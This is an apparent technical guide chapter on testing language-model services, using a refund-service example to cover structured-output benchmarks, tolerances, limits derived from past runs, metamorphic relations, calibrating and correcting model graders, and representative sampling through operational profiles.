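| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 75% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 57% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
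| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 39% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

OpenAI's column isn't directly comparable with the others because it reflects a different model. Its low figures come almost entirely from rejected schemas. OpenAI accepted only 9% of the largest schemas in the table, but every output for those matched its schema. XGrammar accepted 69% of the same schemas and produced a valid output for 41% of those it accepted. A developer learns of a rejected schema on the first day, but one that the software accepts and only partly enforces may cause trouble months later.

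The researchers also ran the four open frameworks on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid data in 45 categories. XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, while XGrammar did so in three.

The results for OpenAI and Google date from early 2025, and both now support more of the language. The ranking of the open frameworks also deserves some caution, because the researchers released the benchmark through the Guidance project and Guidance did best. The refund schema has three fields and no unusual features, so it is close to the easy end of the table, but no framework reached 100% even at that end.

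### Valid structure and correct values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often well-formed output is also correct. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a checked answer. The passages included 5,000 sets of Wikipedia text, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The models received the documents and recordings as transcripts, so their ability to process images or audio could not affect the scores.

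Two of the benchmark's seven measures matter most here. The JSON pass rate is the share of replies that parse and match the schema. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the right answer, and a reply that breaks the schema scores zero. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 99.97% and a value accuracy of 82.5%, but only 48.6% of its replies were right in every field. The highest value accuracy of any model was 83.0% on Wikipedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings.

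In one of the errors, participants in a meeting about a new product had put the target market at 15 to 35 years old, but a model returned "25 to 35". The reply had the right field, the right type and a plausible value, so only a comparison with the transcript could reveal the mistake.

However, some of the 17% of values that the best model got "wrong" on Wikipedia text were correct. Exact matching counts "United States" as an error when the stored answer is "American", and does the same for a correct list in a different order. One of the paper's sample schemas includes a free-text field for reasoning, where almost any rewording would count as an error. The same model scored 88.4% on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. The researchers also estimate that about 3% of the Wikipedia records had faulty reference answers before they corrected the ones they found. They turned off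 the models' reasoning wherever they could, and those models are no longer the strongest available.

Schema enforcement barely changed value accuracy when Singh and colleagues tested it with three models on the meeting transcripts. The changes ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The pass rate rose by almost ten points for both Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. That drop is surprising because schema enforcement is supposed to guarantee the format. One possible cause is that some replies were cut off at the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens.

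### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

The table of refund amounts above shows how a constraint could lower the quality of an answer. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that requiring formats such as JSON weakened models' reasoning. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the problem.

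Galeone's team found that Qwen 2.5-7B gave a correct and usable answer to 74.3% of the school maths problems when a prompt asked for JSON, but to only 32.8% under constrained decoding without that prompt. For Llama 3.1-8B, the constraint raised the figure from 44.4% to 52.5%. Constrained runs also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as runs with no format instructions. The team members work for a company whose prompt-writing tool came out ahead in the paper, so they had some interest in constrained decoding doing poorly.

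Geng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B on the same maths problems and found a small benefit from the constraint. The model scored 80.1% without a constraint and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the framework. On two other reasoning tasks, the constrained scores were equal to the unconstrained ones or up to about three points higher.

The same model, on the same problems and under a JSON constraint, thus scored over 80% in one study and 52.5% in the other. The constraint alone can't explain that gap, but differences in the prompts probably explain much of it. Geng's team used prompts that Kurt had designed for the task, while Galeone's team forced the model's output into a format that the prompt didn't describe. Commercial services avoid this mistake. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a description of the required format to the prompt.

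The order of the fields may also matter. In both studies the schema had a field for reasoning and one for the answer, and a model that writes its reasoning first can use it to work out the answer. In the refund schema the decision comes first, so a model without separate reasoning would choose "refund" or "refuse" before writing any explanation. Putting the reason first is easy to try. Many current models reason in a separate block before responding, and Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to that block, so field order is much less of a concern for them. Anthropic advises against adding a field for step-by-step reasoning, because some of its models may refuse such a request, but a field for a short explanation is fine.

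Results from small models and maths problems are weak evidence about a large model's refund decisions. The shop can measure the effect of enforcement on its own service by running the same cases with and without it and comparing how often the decision and the amount are right. Both prompts should include the format instructions, or the comparison will also measure the effect of changing the prompt.

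### Recording retries

When a reply fails a type check, most services ask the model again. This works well, but it can hide a serious decline in the model's reliability. Suppose the refund service makes up to three attempts, and each fails independently 1% of the time. All three fail for one customer in a million. If a model update raises the failure rate to 10%, one customer in ten has to wait for a second attempt, which the shop pays for. But all three attempts fail for only one customer in a thousand, so a dashboard that shows only final results reports 99.9% success.

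The harness should therefore record the failure rate on the first attempt separately from the rate after retries. Comparing the two also helps to find the cause. If 1% of first attempts fail by chance, retries remove nearly all the failures. If instead 1% of customers send messages so long that the reply always hits the token limit, the failure rate is still 1% after three attempts, and the service needs a higher limit. (Retries inside the service are part of the behaviour under test, unlike rerunning a failed test in the hope that it passes.)

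Retries triggered by a type check do nothing for well-formed but wrong values, such as the £80 refund.

Small fault rates matter more when a task needs many calls. A larger refund service might read the order, search the policy pages, check the courier's records and draft an email, using 20 calls in all. If 1% of calls return a malformed reply, and the faults are independent, the chance that a task meets at least one is

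1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With one retry per call, only about 0.2% of tasks would fail, but the 18% that hit a malformed reply would still be slower and cost more. For 99% of tasks to run without a malformed reply, the fault rate would have to fall to about one call in 2,000.

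## Setting acceptable ranges for values and text

Type checks accept the £80 refund. To reject it, the harness needs a range check, which tests whether a value or a property of a text lies within stated limits. Code can apply some limits with certainty, but others require judgement, which is sometimes wrong. A developer should give each field the most reliable check that suits it.

| Check | Example | Result for the £80 refund | Where it fits |
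|---|---|---|---|
| Domain limit | The amount lies between £0 and the order total | Passes | Every request, including live ones |
| Tolerance | The amount is within half a penny of £30.00 | Fails | Cases with a known answer |
| Linked fields | A refusal has an amount of zero | Passes | Every request |
| Text property | The reason names the lamp | Fails, by luck | Facts that must or must not appear |
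| Similarity | The reason resembles a stored one | Depends on the threshold | Longer texts with a good reference |
| Model grader | The reason agrees with the order record and the policy | Should fail | Requirements that code can't express |

### Domain limits

The customer paid £80, so the refund can't be less than zero or more than £80. This rule can be applied without knowing the correct refund. The harness can check every test case against the total in its order record, and the production code can do the same for live orders. The rule catches a negative refund or a misplaced decimal point that turns £30 into £3,000.

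The £80 cap doesn't catch the overpayment, because the payment is exactly £80. The shop can't fix this by lowering the cap to £79, because it owes the full £80 to any customer whose whole order arrives smashed.

### Tolerance around a known answer

For the lamp, somebody has worked out that the answer is £30.00, so the check can compare the amount with that figure. An absolute tolerance allows a fixed difference, such as half a penny. A relative tolerance allows a difference in proportion to the values, such as 1%. Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, the proposal that added an approximate comparison to the Python language, combines the two:

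|a − b| ≤ max(rel_tol × max(|a|, |b|), abs_tol)

Two values count as close if they satisfy either tolerance. By default, the relative tolerance is one part in a billion and the absolute tolerance is zero.

Refunds need an absolute tolerance of less than a penny, just enough to allow for rounding in how computers store decimals. A relative tolerance of 5% would accept amounts from £28.50 to £31.57 for the lamp, and on a £2,000 sofa it would allow an overpayment of more than £100. Relative tolerances suit quantities whose acceptable error grows with their size, such as a price converted at a slightly different exchange rate. The benchmark grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…" would have accepted it with a relative tolerance of 0.01%.

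A relative tolerance doesn't work when the right answer is zero. If the correct refund is £0 and the service computes 0.001, the difference is 100% of the larger value, so any relative tolerance below 100% rejects it. An absolute tolerance solves the problem, but Barker set its default to zero because no other value suits every use. A test against zero therefore fails the first time, and the developer has to choose a sensible figure. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has a default absolute tolerance of 0.00000001, which is too large for comparing very small numbers. It treats probabilities of one in a billion and five in a billion as equal. Barker resolved to review many of his own NumPy tests for this reason.

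A tolerance shouldn't substitute for a policy decision. If the policy doesn't mention postage, and one expert says the answer is £30.00 while another says £34.99, a tolerance of £5 accepts both answers, but it also accepts £27 and £33, which neither expert would defend. Until the shop decides, the test case should list the two permitted values.

### Rules that link fields

The rule that a refusal has an amount of zero compares two parts of the output. Rules that compare the output with the input can catch more errors. If each case records which items arrived damaged, the harness can require that the refund doesn't exceed their combined price. This check rejects the £80 refund without a stored amount, and a developer can apply it to hundreds of cases after labelling only the damaged items.

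Another useful rule is that any sum of money in the reason must match the amount field. Code can find the sums by searching for a pound sign followed by digits. The rule catches a reply where the amount field is £30 but the customer is told to expect £80. It also rejects a correct reply whose reason mentions "your £80 order", so someone should read the first few failures before trusting the rule.

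### Properties of the text

The reason can be correctly worded in many ways, but code can still check its length, whether it includes the required facts and whether it contains prohibited content. One evaluator Bhardwaj describes checks whether the output contains a given keyword. For the lamp case, a test could require the reason to contain "lamp" and one of "broken", "damaged", "smashed" or "cracked".

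Such a rule passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones. It would pass "We are not refunding the lamp because it was not damaged", which contains both required words, and fail "Your light came in pieces, so here is your money back", which contains neither.

Forbidden content is often easier to check, because some strings should never appear in a reply. A pattern can find a card number, an email address that doesn't belong to the customer, or part of the prompt. It can also catch unauthorised promises such as "free replacement", but it will miss paraphrases such as "we'll send you another one on us".

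Length is easy to measure, and a one-sentence reason that grows into three paragraphs suggests that something has changed. Neither the policy nor the order record gives a maximum number of characters, so the developer has to get that limit from data.

### Limits set from earlier runs

Setting the limit at the longest reason from 20 earlier runs produces too many false alarms. If nothing has changed, the new run and the 20 earlier ones are 21 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the longest. The new run therefore has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the limit. A harness with 50 such checks would raise about 2.4 false alarms on average each time it ran. To reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000 per check, the developer would need 999 earlier runs.

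Machine-learning developers had this problem before language models became common, because training involves random choices and gives a slightly different result each time. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) examines a test from pyPESTO, a library for estimating parameters. The test required the distance between a set of random samples and the correct distribution to be below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs of the same code. The largest distance in the researchers' sample was 0.15, but a later run could still exceed a limit of 0.15, and a limit of 1.0 could hide real bugs.

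Their tool, FLEX, estimates how far the extremes are likely to reach. It borrows a method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to study floods:

1. Run the test 100 times and record the value each time.
2. Choose a threshold and keep only the values above it.
3. Fit a curve to the amounts by which those values exceed the threshold. For a large class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the exponential curve is a special case.
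4. Use the curve to find the limit that an unchanged system would exceed with a chosen probability, such as one in 1,000.

If no curve fits, FLEX collects more runs, up to 3,000. For the pyPESTO test, it produced a limit of 0.2, which the project's developers accepted. In a million further runs, the code stayed below that limit 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the refund service produces 200 reasons, of which 50 are longer than 120 characters, by an average of 16 characters. If the tail is exponential, the chance that a reason is longer than L characters is

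0.25 × exp(−(L − 120) / 16).

Setting the false-alarm probability for each check to 0.001 gives a limit of about 208 characters. Fifty checks with limits like this would raise about one false alarm in every 20 runs of the harness, compared with more than two per run under the first method.

The method can't always supply a limit, and when extreme values are too common, its estimate may be too high to be useful. FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 unreliable tests, but only 17 of the fixes used the fitted curve. Nine others just reran the test after a failure.

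A limit can also be too loose, and developers are less likely to notice because the test keeps passing. *FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues) describes a test of software that attacks machine-learning models. The test required the model's accuracy under attack to be below 0.5. When the researchers changed a minus sign to a plus in the code, the attacks became weaker, but every result was still below 0.5, so the test passed. FASER plants many small faults like this one and searches for the limit that catches the most of them while the working code still passes over 99% of the time. For this test, it set the limit at 0.29. It tightened the limits in 23 of 87 tests, and the share of planted faults that those 23 tests caught rose by an average of 16 percentage points.

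In *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on a larger scale. They generated 21,542 checks for data-science programs and used 30 runs of each program to set tolerances for the values that varied. The tolerances come from Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread. The second column below follows from Chebyshev's formula.

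| Confidence level | Limit, in standard deviations from the mean | Pass rate on unchanged programs | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 96.93% | 82% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 98.58% | 78% |
| 99% | 10 | 100.00% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 100.00% | 71% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the 99% level. A limit of ten standard deviations still catches a surprising 72% of the faults, but most of the checks concern properties of the data, such as column names and size, that hardly vary between runs. Checks on a language model's text would probably miss more faults. The inequality is also very conservative. When values follow a bell curve, Xia and colleagues use a tighter version that needs only about four standard deviations for a one-sided limit at 99%.

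Limits set with Chebyshev's inequality or the fitted curve are based on how the service has behaved, which may differ from how it should behave. If two of the 20 earlier runs wrongly refunded £80 for the lamp, and the limit is the highest earlier refund, the test will accept the same error again. Limits from data are therefore best for properties that have no right answer, such as length, response time and cost.

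### Similarity to a reference

For a longer text, a developer may store a good answer and require new outputs to resemble it. The simplest measure of resemblance is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. These are the scores of three possible replies against the stored reason "The lamp arrived broken, so we are refunding its price."

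| Reason | Acceptable? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp arrived broken, so we are not refunding its price. | no | 0.91 |
| Your order arrived damaged, so we are refunding it in full. | no | 0.31 |
| We're sorry about the damage to your lamp and will return the £30 you paid for it. | yes | 0.08 |

No threshold works here, because both bad replies score higher than the good one. Many teams instead compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings handle synonyms much better, but a sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words, so they can still score as close matches.

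A threshold copied from another project is of little use because similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the kind of text. The developer should collect perhaps 100 outputs, have people label them good or bad, and compare the scores of the two groups. A threshold between the groups will work if their scores barely overlap, but if they overlap heavily, similarity is the wrong measure for the task. Similarity is more useful for a summary of a long document, where a low score often means the summary is off topic, than for a one-sentence reason, where a single word can reverse the meaning.

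### Metamorphic relations

All the checks so far evaluate one output at a time. Metamorphic relations compare related runs and can find faults even when nobody has worked out the answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits the technique to Chen. The tester starts with a source input, changes it in a known way to make a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs have the required relation.

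Two relations suit the refund service:

- **Changing the customer's name must not change the decision.** The tester replaces "Emily Clark" with "Mohammed Iqbal" in the message and the order record and leaves everything else alone.
- **A dearer damaged item must not lower the refund.** The tester raises the lamp's price from £30 to £45 and the order total from £80 to £95.

The tester can apply both relations to thousands of real messages without labelling any of them. However, a service that always refunds the whole order satisfies both, because it ignores the name and its refund rises from £80 to £95 when the lamp's price goes up. It would fail a third relation, which requires the refund to stay the same when the price of an undamaged item rises. To catch a particular mistake, a developer has to work out which change to the input would reveal it.

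Relations can also be wrong. If the shop's policy sends every refund above £40 to a person, the £45 lamp correctly produces a handover with an amount of zero, so the second relation reports a fault that doesn't exist. The tester should restrict it to pairs in which both prices are below £40.

Decisions can differ by chance even when the customer's name has no effect. Suppose the service refunds the lamp in 90% of runs, whatever the name. One run with each name will give different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester should therefore run each version many times and compare how often each decision occurs.

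Bhardwaj groups relations for agents into four families, called permutation, perturbation, composition and oracle. A permutation could list the items in the order record in a different sequence, which shouldn't affect the refund. Researchers have also collected ready-made relations for language tasks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents an open-source tool that implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers have collected. Generic relations, such as replacing a word with a synonym, are easy to apply to a customer's message, but only the shop can supply the ones about prices and damage.

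### Writing criteria for a model grader

Customers' complaints are too varied for a list of keywords, so a model grader has to judge whether the reason is truthful. It needs clear criteria, which for the lamp case might be:

1. Does the reason give the damage to the lamp as the cause of the refund?
2. Does it promise the customer anything other than £30.00?
3. Does it contradict the order record or the refund policy?

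The correct answers are yes, no and no. The grader needs the order record and the policy as well as the reply, because the reply alone can't confirm that the lamp cost £30. Separate yes-or-no questions show which requirement failed. If the prompt asks for a mark out of ten instead, the meaning of a seven is left to the model. An "unable to tell" option, which sends the reply to a person, means the grader doesn't have to guess.

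The developer then calibrates the grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same outputs. A single agreement rate can mislead. If 95% of the outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but detects no faults. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead use two figures: sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Their method treats human labels as the truth and assumes that people have already settled any disagreements, so the shop needs a way to settle them.

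### Biases and random variation in graders

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured several biases in model graders, including authority bias (favouring answers that cite a source), self-enhancement (favouring the grader's own outputs) and refinement bias (changing the verdict when the grader is told that the answer has been revised). The method is a metamorphic test of the grader. The researchers obtained a verdict, introduced the feature that might cause bias, obtained a second verdict, and counted how often the two matched. The shop could do the same by adding "in line with consumer law" to 100 reasons and counting how many verdicts change.

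Random variation can also change a verdict, so the developer should first grade the same 100 unaltered reasons twice. Suppose four verdicts change between those passes. If five change after the phrase is added, there is little evidence of bias, but if 30 change, the phrase is influencing the grader.

Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random variation. If a grader passes a certain reply 80% of the time, the majority of three verdicts passes it about 90% of the time. This reduces errors when the reply is good but increases them when it is bad. The developer must also calibrate the majority verdict, because its error rates differ from those of a single verdict.

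Researchers have tried to remove biases statistically. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preference labels to correct errors that differ between groups of outputs. According to the paper, the correction may not work for groups absent from the labelled data. For the refund service, labels that cover only damaged goods might not correct the grader's errors on late deliveries. The correction also carries over any faults in the human labels.

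### Correcting the reported pass rate

Even a grader without any of these biases reports the wrong pass rate if it makes mistakes. Suppose calibration shows that the grader passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, and that it passes 80% of the service's outputs overall. If θ is the true pass rate, the grader's passes consist of 95% of the good outputs and 40% of the rest:

0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ) = 0.80

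Solving this gives θ = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. In 1,000 outputs, about 727 are good and the grader passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad ones, which brings the total to 800. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The specificity here is 60%, because the grader rejects 60% of the bad outputs.

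This grader overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below 89% and understates it above that. A service with a true pass rate of 95% would score about 92%. If the shop applied its 95% requirement directly to the grader's score, even a perfect service would barely meet it, because the grader rejects 5% of good outputs.

Improvements also look smaller than they are. Each rise of ten points in the true rate adds only 5.5 points to the score.

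The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the raw score and these estimates. Suppose the raw score of 80% comes from 1,000 graded outputs, and the error rates come from 100 good and 100 bad outputs labelled by people. The 95% interval for the true pass rate then runs from about 64% to 82%. An interval based on the raw score alone would run from about 78% to 82%, which excludes the corrected figure of 73%. Even with an unlimited number of graded outputs, the interval would still extend about eight points on either side, and only more human labels would narrow it further.

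Labels for bad outputs are harder to collect. If 5% of outputs are bad, people have to read about 2,000 to find 100 bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten labels of each kind, and using the results to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs. The shop can also use bad outputs from earlier versions of the service, provided their faults are as easy for the grader to detect as those in current outputs.

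### When the correction fails

The denominator in the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors. The refund grader has a J of 0.55, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes almost two points in the corrected rate, and with a J of 0.1 it would become ten.

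*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that J can vary greatly depending on which model's answers are being graded. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked two smaller models' answers to maths and biology questions. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is barely better than guessing. In one comparison that used the same grader error rates for both models, the corrected scores ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

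The same thing could happen when the shop updates its model. Suppose the new model's bad replies are more fluent, so the grader passes 60% of them instead of 40%, while the true pass rate falls from 73% to 65%. The pass rate the grader reports rises from 80% to about 83%. If the developer corrects this figure with the old error rates, the estimate is 78%, which looks like a rise of five points even though the true rate fell by eight.

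The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of outputs from each version. PPI++, an estimator designed for such samples, starts with the pass rate people found and adds a multiple of the difference between the grader's average score on the unlabelled outputs and its average on the labelled ones. If people pass 65% of the new version's labelled sample, and the grader passes 82% of that sample and 83% of the rest, the estimate is between 65% and 66% for any multiple from zero to one.

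In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the grader was weak or treated the two models differently. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because PPI-type methods can become biased when the labelled outputs differ from the ones under test. These findings are compatible because the formula relies on the grader's error rates staying the same, while PPI++ relies on the labelled sample being representative. A developer can ensure the sample is representative by drawing it at random from the outputs of the version under test.

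Labelling a sample after every prompt edit would be expensive. Fiedler accepts that a team can reuse its error rates after showing that they are stable for a particular grader and set of models. To show this, the team should calculate J for each version and a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the team can't safely share the error rates. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence, since a small sample could easily miss a real difference. Fiedler also warns that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two versions are nearly equal.

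## Choosing representative inputs

A pass rate measures performance only on the cases tested. If the shop tests its refund service on 400 simple complaints about damaged goods, a score of 99% doesn't show how the service handles customers who say a parcel never came when the courier has a signature for it. To predict how the service will treat real customers, the developer needs test cases that cover similar kinds of requests in similar proportions.

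The developer should first decide what population the result is meant to describe. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) describes the population for software as the set of all possible scenarios of use, each represented at its true frequency. For the refund service, the population is every message and order record that will arrive while the current version is running. Most of those messages don't exist yet, so the developer has to estimate the population from past requests.

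### The operational profile

An operational profile is a complete list of the tasks a system performs, with the probability of each. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the method to a 1987 book by John Musa and two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

Musa explains the procedure in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, using a disguised AT&T call-forwarding product:

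1. List the operations, which are the major tasks the system carries out.
2. Estimate how often each one occurs.
3. Divide the test cases in the same proportions. Processing fax calls received 17% of the 500 cases, or 85.
4. Within each operation, sort the inputs into equivalence classes, which are sets of values that the software processes differently from one another. Choose between the classes with equal probability. For faxes, one class was numbers in the local calling area.
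5. When running the tests, adjust the frequencies for operations where a failure would be critical.

Musa's (1999) slides for the same product split voice calls by whether the subscriber had a pager and whether anyone answered. For a language model, the groups should also separate easy requests from hard ones. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) chooses groups whose members are about equally difficult, based on features such as the type of task and the evidence available.

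Requests to the refund service could be divided into three groups. High-value requests concern orders above £500, whether or not they are disputed. Among the rest, disputed requests are those where the customer's account conflicts with the order record, and routine requests are those the record is enough to decide. Each request then belongs to exactly one group. The developer should define the groups by the input alone. If "difficult" meant "the service passed it to a person", a prompt edit could move requests between groups.

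Musa found that developers expected more trouble estimating the frequencies than they actually had. The business side of a company often holds usage data that its programmers don't know about, and a business case for a new product usually contains estimates. A small log leaves more doubt. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each group's expected share:

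from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s),

where M is the number of requests in the log, m is the number in the group, and s is a small constant that controls the weight of prior assumptions. If two of 200 logged requests are high-value and s is 2, the range runs from about 1% to 2%. Musa argued that even a profile with errors is far better than none.

When customers exchange several messages with the service, knowing how common each request is isn't enough. The National Academies' volume describes usage models, which list the states a session can be in and the probability of each move between them. After a refusal, perhaps 60% of customers stop writing, 30% send a photograph and 10% ask for a manager. Drawing each move at random according to these probabilities produces test conversations in realistic proportions.

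### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the operational profile to language models and distinguishes two purposes of testing. Developers use debug testing to find failures and fix their causes, and they deliberately favour hard or suspicious inputs. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

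The number of faults is a poor measure of reliability, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

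Reliability also depends on each user's mix of tasks. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was split evenly between the two kinds would see a success rate of about 73%, and one whose work was 90% the easier kind would see about 87%.

### Where cases come from

| Source | Main use | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Live logs | Real wording and real frequencies | Reflect past customers, products and policies |
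| Expert-written cases | Rare situations with a known right answer | Clearer and more complete than real messages |
| Past failures | Preventing a known fault from returning | Include only the faults that somebody noticed |
| Model-generated inputs | Large numbers and unusual combinations | Have no known frequency in real use |

Live logs are the best source for estimating the pass rate. But the logged messages don't come with correct answers, and if the developer takes the answers from old staff decisions, the tests will count the staff's mistakes as correct. Logs also reflect the system that collected them. For example, if an old web form cut messages off at 200 characters, the logs will have no long complaints to test with. Zhao adds that important groups may appear rarely in the logs and that recorded feedback is selective.

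Selective feedback particularly affects test cases built from past failures. A customer who receives £10 too little will probably write again, while one who receives £80 for a £30 lamp has little reason to. A collection based on complaints will therefore contain many underpayments and few overpayments. Auditing a random sample of payments would find both.

An expert who knows the refund policy tends to write test messages that include every detail the policy requires, but real customers forget to name the item or write several sentences about how the courier behaved. Experts are most useful for situations the log doesn't contain, such as a product that goes on sale next month.

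Models can write thousands of messages for little money, and some tools use them to search for failures. *STELLAR* (2026) represents each input as a list of numbers, scores the application's response, and looks for inputs whose responses an oracle marks as failures. Its examples of difficult inputs include spelling errors and unusual phrasing. If such a search produces 100 messages and the service fails on 60, the developer has 60 useful bug reports, but 60% is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use, because the search selected messages that were likely to cause failures.

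A public benchmark is a poor substitute for any of these. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates operational profiles from four benchmarks and weights the groups by dataset size. That is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but a dataset's size depends on how many questions its makers collected, not on how often users ask such questions. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells British police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had.

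### Random and stratified sampling

In a simple random sample, every logged request has the same chance of selection. A developer who scrolls through the log and picks "typical" messages doesn't have one, because people skip messages that are dull or hard to follow. If the service runs once on each of n sampled requests and a share p of the replies pass, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, is

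SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 400 requests and a pass rate of 97%, it is about 0.9 percentage points. (Dividing a fixed budget between new inputs and repeated runs is a separate calculation.)

Suppose 90% of the shop's traffic is routine, 9% is disputed and 1% is high-value. A proportional sample of 400 contains 360 routine requests, 36 disputed ones and only four high-value ones. If the service handles 70% of high-value requests correctly, there is a 24% chance that all four pass and the shop sees no problem.

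Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each group, so the developer can choose its size. Each group's pass rate then counts in proportion to its share of traffic, whatever the number of cases. If group h has share W, pass rate p and sample size n, the formulas are:

overall pass rate = Σ Wₕpₕ

SE = √( Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

The shop decides to test 200 routine, 100 disputed and 100 high-value requests:

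| Group | Share of traffic | Cases | Pass rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 200 | 98% | 88.2 points |
| Disputed | 9% | 100 | 90% | 8.1 points |
| High-value | 1% | 100 | 70% | 0.7 points |
| **All traffic** | **100%** | **400** | | **97.0%** |

The standard error of the overall rate is 0.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from the routine group. If the developer simply counted passes, they would get 356 out of 400, or 89%. That would be the pass rate for a shop where a quarter of all requests concern expensive orders.

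The extra high-value cases make the overall estimate slightly less precise, since a proportional stratified sample of 400 would have a standard error of 0.8 points. But they reduce the standard error for the high-value group from 23 points with four cases to less than five with 100. The most precise overall estimate comes from a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which makes each group's sample proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). Here, that gives 320, 68 and 12 cases, and 12 is too few to learn much about the last group.

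The shop must report the 70% alongside the 97.0%, because the overall figure barely changes with it. If the service failed every high-value request, the overall rate would fall only to 96.3%, which is within one standard error of the current result. Yet high-value requests could account for most of the losses. In 10,000 requests, the service would make about 300 mistakes, 30 of them on high-value orders. If each of those cost £500 and each of the others cost £20, the 30 mistakes would cost £15,000 and the remaining 270 would cost £5,400.

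Errors in the profile matter less than one might expect. If the high-value share were really 2%, and the share of routine requests correspondingly lower, the overall rate would be 96.7%.

### Boundary cases

Errors often occur near a rule's cutoff. If the refund policy lasts 30 days, the developer should test orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old. If the service passes refunds above £40 to a person, the developer should test refunds of £39.99, £40.00 and £40.01. Other useful cases include an empty message, an order whose only item was free, and a message about two parcels.

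A random sample would contain few boundary cases, but the shop wants every one of them to work, however rare. The developer should report their results separately and leave them out of the traffic-weighted rate, because adding 50 boundary cases to the routine group could lower the reported pass rate even though customers' experience hadn't changed. Failures too rare to appear in either set need safeguards outside the test harness.

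### Rewordings of the same request

Faghih and colleagues found that the wording of a request affects correctness more than random sampling does. They tried each question in several wordings, usually between seven and ten, and called it "brittle" for a model that answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle in TruthfulQA and 37% in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The figure was between 20% and 24% on two maths benchmarks and a test of tool calls. It was 6% on SimpleQA, where the models got most questions wrong in every wording.

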